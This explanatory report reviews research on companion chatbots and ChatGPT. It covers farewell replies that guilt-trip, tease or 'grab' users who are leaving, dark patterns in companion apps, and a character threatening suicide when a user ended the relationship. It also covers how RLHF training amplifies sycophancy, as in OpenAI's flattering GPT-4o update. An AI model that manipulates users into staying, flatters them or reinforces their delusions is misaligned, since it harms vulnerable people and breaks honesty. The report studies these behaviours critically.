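The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some ignored the user's goodbye, and some described holding the user back, as in "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*".

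Even excluding replies that only suggested the user was leaving too soon, about a quarter of those from the five apps would still count as manipulation. It seems harsh to apply that word to the excluded replies, since friends also drag out goodbyes and "You're leaving already?" is ordinary politeness. But a friend who begs someone to stay gives up their own evening and eventually has to stop, while a chatbot can do it every night and the company may profit each time.

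### An experiment with a chatbot called Jessie

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

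In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app that ended with one of these replies. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The table shows these results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies on the real apps. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Time spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
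|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| User is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Goodbye ignored | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

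All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral farewell. The most effective was the teaser: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after a goodbye rose by up to 14-fold. That is accurate for the number of messages, but the baseline is an average of only 0.23 messages, since hardly anyone writes again after a neutral farewell. The teaser kept people for 82 more seconds. Even once a day, that would add up to only about eight hours a year, so lost time is probably not the main harm.

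People spent much of the extra conversation trying again to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the exchanges in which participants had written back, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, including some whom the chatbot had just "grabbed". One participant offered to talk again after eight that evening.

### Curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment

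The tactics would be hard to call harmful if people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, so De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read the chatbot's reply. They tested whether each tactic increased a particular feeling, and whether people who felt it more strongly then engaged more with the chatbot.

Curiosity helped explain why the teaser worked. Anger helped explain why participants wrote more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry participants sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

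This kind of analysis is weaker than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about the teaser. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 among those who received it and about 51 among those who got a neutral farewell, while enjoyment averaged about 57 in both groups. The teaser worked equally well after five or 15 minutes of chat, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

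The enjoyment questions were about whether continuing would be pleasant, not whether it had been, so they don't rule out that some people stayed out of curiosity and then liked what they heard. Still, the results show that the teaser kept people in the conversation without making it more appealing, which is a reasonable sign of manipulation.

The cruder tactics could lose a company customers. Intention to quit rose sharply when the chatbot claimed to be hurt or used language of restraint, but it was about the same after the teaser as after a neutral farewell. In Karpas's podcast episode *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own results differ slightly, because readers did rate the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently not manipulative enough to make them want to quit. Nobody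 in this experiment had a real app to give up, so people might respond differently when leaving one.

### What happens to people who are attached

The participants had talked to Jessie for 15 minutes, were paid to do so and said goodbye when told to. The researchers recruited them from the general population and did not select them for loneliness. By contrast, about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier finding by De Freitas cited in Harvard Gazette.

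The results might differ for users who are attached to a chatbot. They could feel guilt that a stranger would not, or they could have learned to ignore the pleading. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats.

One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed it, but the farewell conversation "made [her] second-guess everything". When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he began reassuring it. Another woman's companion asked every morning whether she really loved him, and no answer was enough. These people did feel responsible for their chatbots, so the experiment may have found no guilt effect because its participants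 had known the chatbot only briefly.

The worst case involved a character on Character.AI that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. When the woman who was "dating" him tried to end the relationship, the character wrote that he would kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another such relationship. A crisis protocol that checks only what users write would miss this threat because the chatbot wrote it.

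Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on social media and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. In one of the kinder exchanges they report, the woman who later wanted to delete Replika told her companion that she would like to go out and talk to people. It encouraged her but added that she would always have it.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The average user of companion apps may therefore be at little risk, while a small group finds them very hard to stop using.

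### Levels, coins and paid intimacy

An app can make leaving hard well before a user tries to leave. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a fixed script on each app, which involved signing up, trying the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and going through the steps to cancel. Two researchers independently reviewed the post-sign-up part of each app's recordings for dark patterns, meaning design features that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

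The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps. The types of patterns they found are more informative than the total, since an app with more screens has more places for them to appear, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether something was manipulation or just marketing.

Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription page, so users who collect it also see the offer. Linky also has slot-machine games and lets users spend currency on random draws for rare cards. HiWaifu plays a full-screen advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

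The same three apps that give daily rewards also assign levels to the relationship. Users move up by taking certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Users can also spend in-app currency on things for their companion. Someone who leaves one of these apps loses their level and any unspent currency as well as the companion. Replika's avatar responds happily to purchases and appears in the background of the subscription page. On Paradot, a researcher read that the character was forming memories, clicked to see them and got a request to upgrade.

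Human-like design makes leaving an app feel like a personal loss. Rauh and colleagues counted 171 examples of such design, more than a third of which implied that the character had feelings, desires or other inner states. Characters often claimed a connection with the user almost immediately. When the researchers wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's character asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and then walked away.

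These were single replies to a new user, so they don't show how often each app responds this way. But four of the five apps also gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe, which makes an emotional appeal to stay matter more.

### Traits that may cause harm

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest how such features might do lasting damage. They link each of 18 traits to possible causes and harms, and examine four of the traits in detail. They call most of these links speculative, so their work is best read as a list of hypotheses to test.

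Companion chatbots can discourage users from leaving by showing high attachment anxiety, which covers neediness, jealousy and distress when the user is busy. Knox and colleagues think this could lead people to see less of their friends to avoid upsetting the chatbot. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend when her chatbot sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

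Companion apps can also make users feel protective of them. This has some experimental support. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it had objected to being turned off, and many said they felt sorry for it. The same sympathy could keep someone paying for an app they no longer want, or make people reluctant to shut down a system they believe is dangerous.

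Human relationships change when people move away, lose interest or die, while a companion chatbot can stay as available as it was on the first day. One Replika user on Reddit worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to her, and could not bring himself to delete the account. But a company can also end the relationship overnight by closing or changing its product, as Replika users found in 2023 when the company removed erotic role play.

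Knox and colleagues suggest designing gentler endings, for instance by having a companion grow more independent over time. In the 1990s, children were distressed when neglected Tamagotchis, a type of digital pet, died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. A planned departure might still hurt an isolated adult who depends on a companion, so it would make sense to test the idea before imposing it on anyone.

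The advice on ordinary goodbyes is less risky. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally and let users leave without guilt. It also advises against chatbots expressing jealousy or distress when a user leaves. Users would seem to lose nothing if companies followed this advice, except perhaps in role play they have chosen.

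### Can software detect overreliance?

Companies could also try to identify users who are struggling to leave. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in their donated conversations, where human readers had marked 14 behaviours related to overreliance. The behaviours appeared in under 10% of users' messages, and five conversations contained 61% of the marked messages.

The researchers ran three open-weight models on their own computers to keep the conversations private. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard for detecting the behaviour satisfactorily. No set-up met it for the other two, which were compulsively returning to the chatbot and no longer needing to talk to other people. These are among the most worrying signs, but the readers had found only one example of the first and five of the second, so there was very little to test.

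The successes may not carry over to a real app either. One message in five showed the target behaviour in the tests, but emotional dependence appeared in only about one message in 70 in the donated conversations. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a detector catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. Then 80% of its flags would be right in the tests, but fewer than 20% would be right at the rate found in the donated conversations. A real detector might do better on everyday chat, because half of the negative examples in the tests were deliberately difficult, but a company still should not lock someone out of an app because of a single flag.

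Nguyen and colleagues recommend watching for recurring patterns and matching the response to the evidence. If a user keeps asking the chatbot to judge their feelings, the chatbot might first ask what the user thinks. The researchers also warn that such monitoring means analysing people's most private conversations, and that a company could use the results to increase engagement. That risk is serious because a list of the users who find it hardest to leave would be valuable to a company trying to keep them.

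### How the money affects the design

Companion apps earn money mostly from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, which give companies slightly different incentives. Advertising earns money when people look at the screen, so it rewards long or frequent visits. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, and every reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, so a subscription business has less reason to prolong a chat than to prevent a cancellation. In-app purchases reward whatever makes people want to buy, including affection.

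The farewell figures only partly fit this logic. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies, while Chai had the lowest of the five commercial apps. Flourish had no paid extras, but it is also a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and focuses on wellbeing. Any of these differences could explain why it produced no manipulative replies.

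Companion apps may reply manipulatively to goodbyes without anyone having planned it. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from how companies train and optimise their models. Knox and colleagues add that models may pick up jealousy from fiction and online forums. Users also choose some of this behaviour, since Character.AI offers a character called "possessive boyfriend". On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues tested randomly selected popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy. Clingy characters are a less convincing explanation for Replika, which markets a single caring companion and still replied manipulatively to 31% of goodbyes.

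Flourish is the best evidence that companies have a choice. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate under the same test is probably below 2%. A company may not have intended its chatbot to plead with users, but it can check for this behaviour and change it. If the company knows about the behaviour and leaves it in place, it matters much less who first intended it.

Customers probably won't force the change by themselves. They may abandon an app whose replies are threatening or whiny, but the teaser kept people longest and did not make readers more likely to want to quit. A company that tested replies only for time spent and cancellations would keep it. Reminders that the companion is a machine don't address this either, since most users already know that.

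A rule about how companion apps respond to goodbyes would be easier to enforce than one about overreliance. A regulator could open new accounts, say goodbye a few hundred times and read the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. It wouldn't need to read anyone's private conversations or prove what a company intended. Catching behaviour that appears only after weeks of use would require longer test conversations.

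## GPT-4o: a flattering assistant, its correction and its withdrawal

Some people became deeply attached to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. They did so although ChatGPT is a general assistant without the relationship levels or in-app currency of a companion app. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update within days. The company later withdrew the model, which dismayed the people most attached to it.

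### How ratings turn into flattery

Training on human ratings can unintentionally make a chatbot sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model's answers are scored during training using several reward signals, including user approval, correctness and safety. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects them. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β sets how strongly the training favours high-reward replies. Agreement becomes more common whenever the average multiplier is larger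 for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user.

For example, suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and training multiplies the probability of agreeing by twice as much as the probability of correcting. The odds of agreement go from 30:70 to 60:70, so the model agrees 46% of the time. A model that started at 1% would rise to about 2%. Training therefore shifts a model most where it was unsure, which is probably common with personal questions.

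When training pushes a model only gently towards higher rewards, a slight average preference for agreement is enough to make it more sycophantic. When training pushes harder, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can have the same effect, even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this predicted how a model's behaviour would change. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. That should work best when someone can check whether the user is wrong, which is hard to do for a family quarrel.

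### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, all of which are more dangerous than flattery for someone in distress.

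OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to cause the problem. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

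OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

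The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and how much people used the model. A flattering model should do well on all three, and much the same kind of evidence had probably made the model too agreeable. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update. In its first statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

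OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. OpenAI's account is unusually frank about a bad decision, but it does not estimate how many people the update harmed. Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o also did not make ChatGPT impartial.

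### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. One was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the flattering update. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Because every post in this set had the same verdict, any error counted as flattery, so some of the 51% may be ordinary misjudgement.

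On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models also endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did. The main calculation left out replies that took no explicit side, which were most of them, so a typical model had only 885 left. Counting the excluded replies in different ways gave the same pattern.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot built on GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how the supportive reply or chatbot changed people's average answers compared with the critical one.

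| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, willingness to repair the relationship differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was modest, but it came from a single conversation. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

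People also trusted the supportive chatbot more. In the live chats they rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Labelling a reply as AI made people trust it less but didn't significantly change its effect on their judgement. AI disclosure therefore looks unpromising as a remedy, since users can know the adviser is a machine, doubt it and still come away more certain that they're right.

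The experiments' biggest weakness is that they had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that they told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because harsh criticism made people more apologetic. The researchers also report that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral adviser would be hard to design.

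No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, either. Being less willing to apologise is bad for someone who behaved badly, but it could be good for someone whose partner blames them for everything. A chatbot given only one side of the story can't easily tell these people apart. It could at least ask what the other person would say, but the supportive chatbot was less likely to bring up that person's point of view.

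### Evidence that flattering advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a comparison group that received no AI advice, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investing or sharing money. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided alone. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the person's leaning.

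AI advice closed about a fifth of the gap between people who started on opposite sides. Flattering advice would widen that gap if it pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, and 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to widen. The advice was slanted but still contained useful information, and Conlon and Schwardmann think people who expect some flattery may discount it. When the pair told the AI to flatter more, the benefit almost disappeared.

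This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none for ordinary decisions, but much weaker evidence about people in distress. Someone deciding how to invest has little self-image at stake, and can discount flattery more easily than someone who needs to hear that a break-up wasn't their fault.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people like flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the supportive chatbot, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more flattering one slightly less useful and enjoyable. But the first study compared flattery with disapproval, and the second compared a lot of flattery with a moderate amount. People may like some validation and get tired of too much.

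### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. All gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024, so the industry does not seem to have reduced or increased this kind of sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode.

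Models differ in which kinds of pushback sway them, and a single score can hide large differences. A company that tested only one kind could easily think its model was firm. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave 11 recent models short moral stories, added one line in which the user pushed back, and asked for the verdict again. They repeated each test without that line to isolate the effect of the pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback. When the user only mildly questioned the answer, the effect was about 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed more by mild questioning (22 points) than by the opposite opinion (13 points).

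The effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger when a model's own answers to a story had been almost evenly split than when they had all agreed. This fits Shapira and colleagues' mathematics. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage or cut off a parent is probably asking about a close case, where the model is most likely to adopt the view they already hold. Pushback did not shift Claude Opus 5's answers even in close cases, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

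OpenAI has also broadened its own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18 and on conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger, as in Sewell Setzer's last exchange with a Character.AI character. These tests use deliberately difficult examples, so they can compare models but not show how often they fail in everyday use.

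### Counting users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, with separate figures for attachment, psychosis or mania, and suicide. It estimates that about 0.15% of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that 0.15% of users is 1.2 million people.

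The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The estimates also include false alarms. When a condition is rare, these can make up a large share of the flags, as they can with software that looks for overreliance. OpenAI warns that small changes in method could change its figures a lot.

Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. OpenAI points out that any service with so many users will include people in distress, and some people probably turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. But a chatbot could still make an existing illness worse without changing how many people have one.

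OpenAI is well placed to investigate because it already tests new versions on some of its users before release. It could compare signs of distress among people who get a new version with those among similar people who keep the old one. It would need about 150,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%.

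### How a chatbot can reinforce a delusion

The press often calls delusions that develop or deepen during long chats "chatbot psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. A chatbot that tends to agree with users could plausibly contribute by treating a user's suspicion as reasonable. That reply stays in the transcript, so the model's next reply is likely to fit it, and a memory feature may carry the idea into later conversations. A friend would probably become worried or bored and change the subject.

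The mechanism fits what experiments have found about sycophancy, but Cheng and colleagues did not study people with delusions, and we can't tell from news reports how often this happens. OpenAI has warned that flattery can reinforce negative emotions, which shows that it takes the risk seriously.

OpenAI gives an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to a frightened user who writes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this, then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a doctor, friend or relative. A sycophantic model fails to offer this kindness without also agreeing with the user.

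OpenAI used automated grading to test an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and reported that it behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. Clinicians counted 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated version than from GPT-4o in such conversations. The clinicians often disagreed about the right reply, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's tests.

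### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT guided him towards taking his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so that update cannot have played a part. If the allegations are true, the kind of model that OpenAI later went back to was already dangerous.

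*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more suits filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight of them. Florida had sued in June. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed a dozen other suits in California, filed four of the five private suits. The fifth is a proposed class action over children's data.

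The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. They also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so their agreement doesn't come from eight independent investigations.

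No court has made findings on these allegations. Misleading safety claims may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death, because a court can compare what a company told the public with what it knew. OpenAI's account of the April update could help either side. It shows that the company released the update despite its testers' doubts, but also that the company withdrew it within days and probably did not intend the flattery. The case for deliberate manipulation would be stronger if internal documents showed that OpenAI knew a model was making people dependent and kept it for that reason.

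### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, which upset some users. The company reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got the model back. Some users had become attached to its people-pleasing style.

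On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. For a service used by hundreds of millions of people, that could still mean several hundred thousand. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so its share among those who could must have been higher.

Replika's users had a similar experience in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Shortly afterwards, Replika removed erotic role play. Many users found that chatbots that had been affectionate the day before now rejected them. Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

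De Freitas and colleagues studied reactions to Replika's change. Users often felt that something else had replaced the companion they knew. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and to think less of the new one. This may explain why offering GPT-4o's users a more capable model didn't console them, since it was still a different partner from the one they had lost.

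There is a good case for retiring a model like GPT-4o anyway. The people who most want to keep a flattering model may be those whom flattery harms most, and their attachment is not evidence that the model helps them. OpenAI's clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. But that comparison came after GPT-4o was first removed. The August 2025 GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted only half the time on the automated version of the test, so there was less reason then to think forcing people to switch would protect them.

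The case against withdrawing a model is that doing so hurts the people it is meant to protect, all at once and perhaps when they have nobody else to talk to. It may also lead them to less safe alternatives. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some people were making their own replacements. These may lack the protections OpenAI had added to ChatGPT, such as passing sensitive conversations to a safer model.

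On balance, it seems right to retire a model that handles distressed users worse than its successor does, but a company that has let people become dependent on a model owes them a careful ending. It could give months of notice, explain why the model is going, and try to keep what people valued. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, approval of people's behaviour made a large difference to how they judged the conflict, while a warm tone made no significant difference. A successor might therefore be able to keep GPT-4o's warmth without its flattery, although a single written reply is very different from a relationship of many months.

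Keeping replacement models available for longer would also help. OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by citing improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026. Anyone who had switched to one of them on the day GPT-4o was retired lost that model 26 days later.

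## What trials show about companion chatbots and loneliness

A companion app could make users less lonely even if it pleads with them to stay. Several randomised trials have tested whether chatbots reduce loneliness, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in when researchers measured loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with.

### Relief within 15 minutes

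*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the most favourable evidence. In April 2023, people recruited online spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion that ran on GPT-3, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who chatted with the companion, and by about the same amount among those who chatted with a stranger. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing and did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube.

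The researchers concluded that the companion worked as well as a person. But only 54 people chatted with the companion and 46 with a person, and the reported figures imply that the companion could have been 6 or 7 points better or worse. The human partners were also strangers taking part in the same study, so this was a weak comparison with human company.

A later experiment with 1,381 people helps explain why the companion reduced loneliness. All of them chatted with GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a caring companion, a businesslike assistant, or a chatbot limited to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, but did not fall with the task-only chatbot. People felt more "heard" by the companion, scoring it 71 out of 100 against 25 for the assistant, and this difference statistically explained most of its advantage.

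De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in April 2024. One group chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only answered questions about loneliness. Of those who finished, 314 were in the chat group and 362 in the control group. Loneliness dropped by about 6 points on average during a chat, and people who had just chatted were about 5 points less lonely than the control group.

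The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. The chatting group's loneliness averaged 37 before its daily sessions, while the control group's averaged between 33 and 37 on days two, three and five. So people who chatted every day seem to have begun each session about as lonely as people who never chatted. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas acknowledges that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. A few minutes of relief every evening may still be worth having, even without a lasting reduction in loneliness.

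### A stranger, a journal and word games

Chatbots have done less well in trials that measured lasting loneliness and gave the comparison group something to do. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student or a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

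Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did, although students' bad moods lifted just after they texted it. That immediate improvement fits the results of De Freitas and colleagues, who mostly measured loneliness just after a chat.

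Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kindness doesn't explain why it failed. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and giving support may be part of what makes a friendship. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party, and by the end, a third of the students in the human group had exchanged contact details to stay in touch.

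The comparison favoured the human partners in one respect, because those pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. According to De Freitas's review, it is also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, but this can't fully explain Sam's result, since texting a person did help.

Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a 21-day trial in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. The 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day on their assigned activity. The researchers found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. People who chatted reported a growing desire to connect with other people during the first two weeks, whereas critics of companion apps might expect that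 desire to decline.

This trial was too small to be conclusive. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), but it would probably miss the effects of 0.1 or 0.2 that larger trials have found. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for university students, did find that loneliness fell faster among the app's users, but the standardised effect was only 0.03.

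### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial together, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

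Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused these changes.

The trial is more useful for comparing versions of the chatbot. People assigned to either voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those assigned to text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their topics. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

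Even these comparisons are not purely experimental, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people chatted. The expressive voice led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The adjustment therefore compares a typical voice user, who talks for about six minutes, with a text user who is keener than most, which partly undoes the random assignment.

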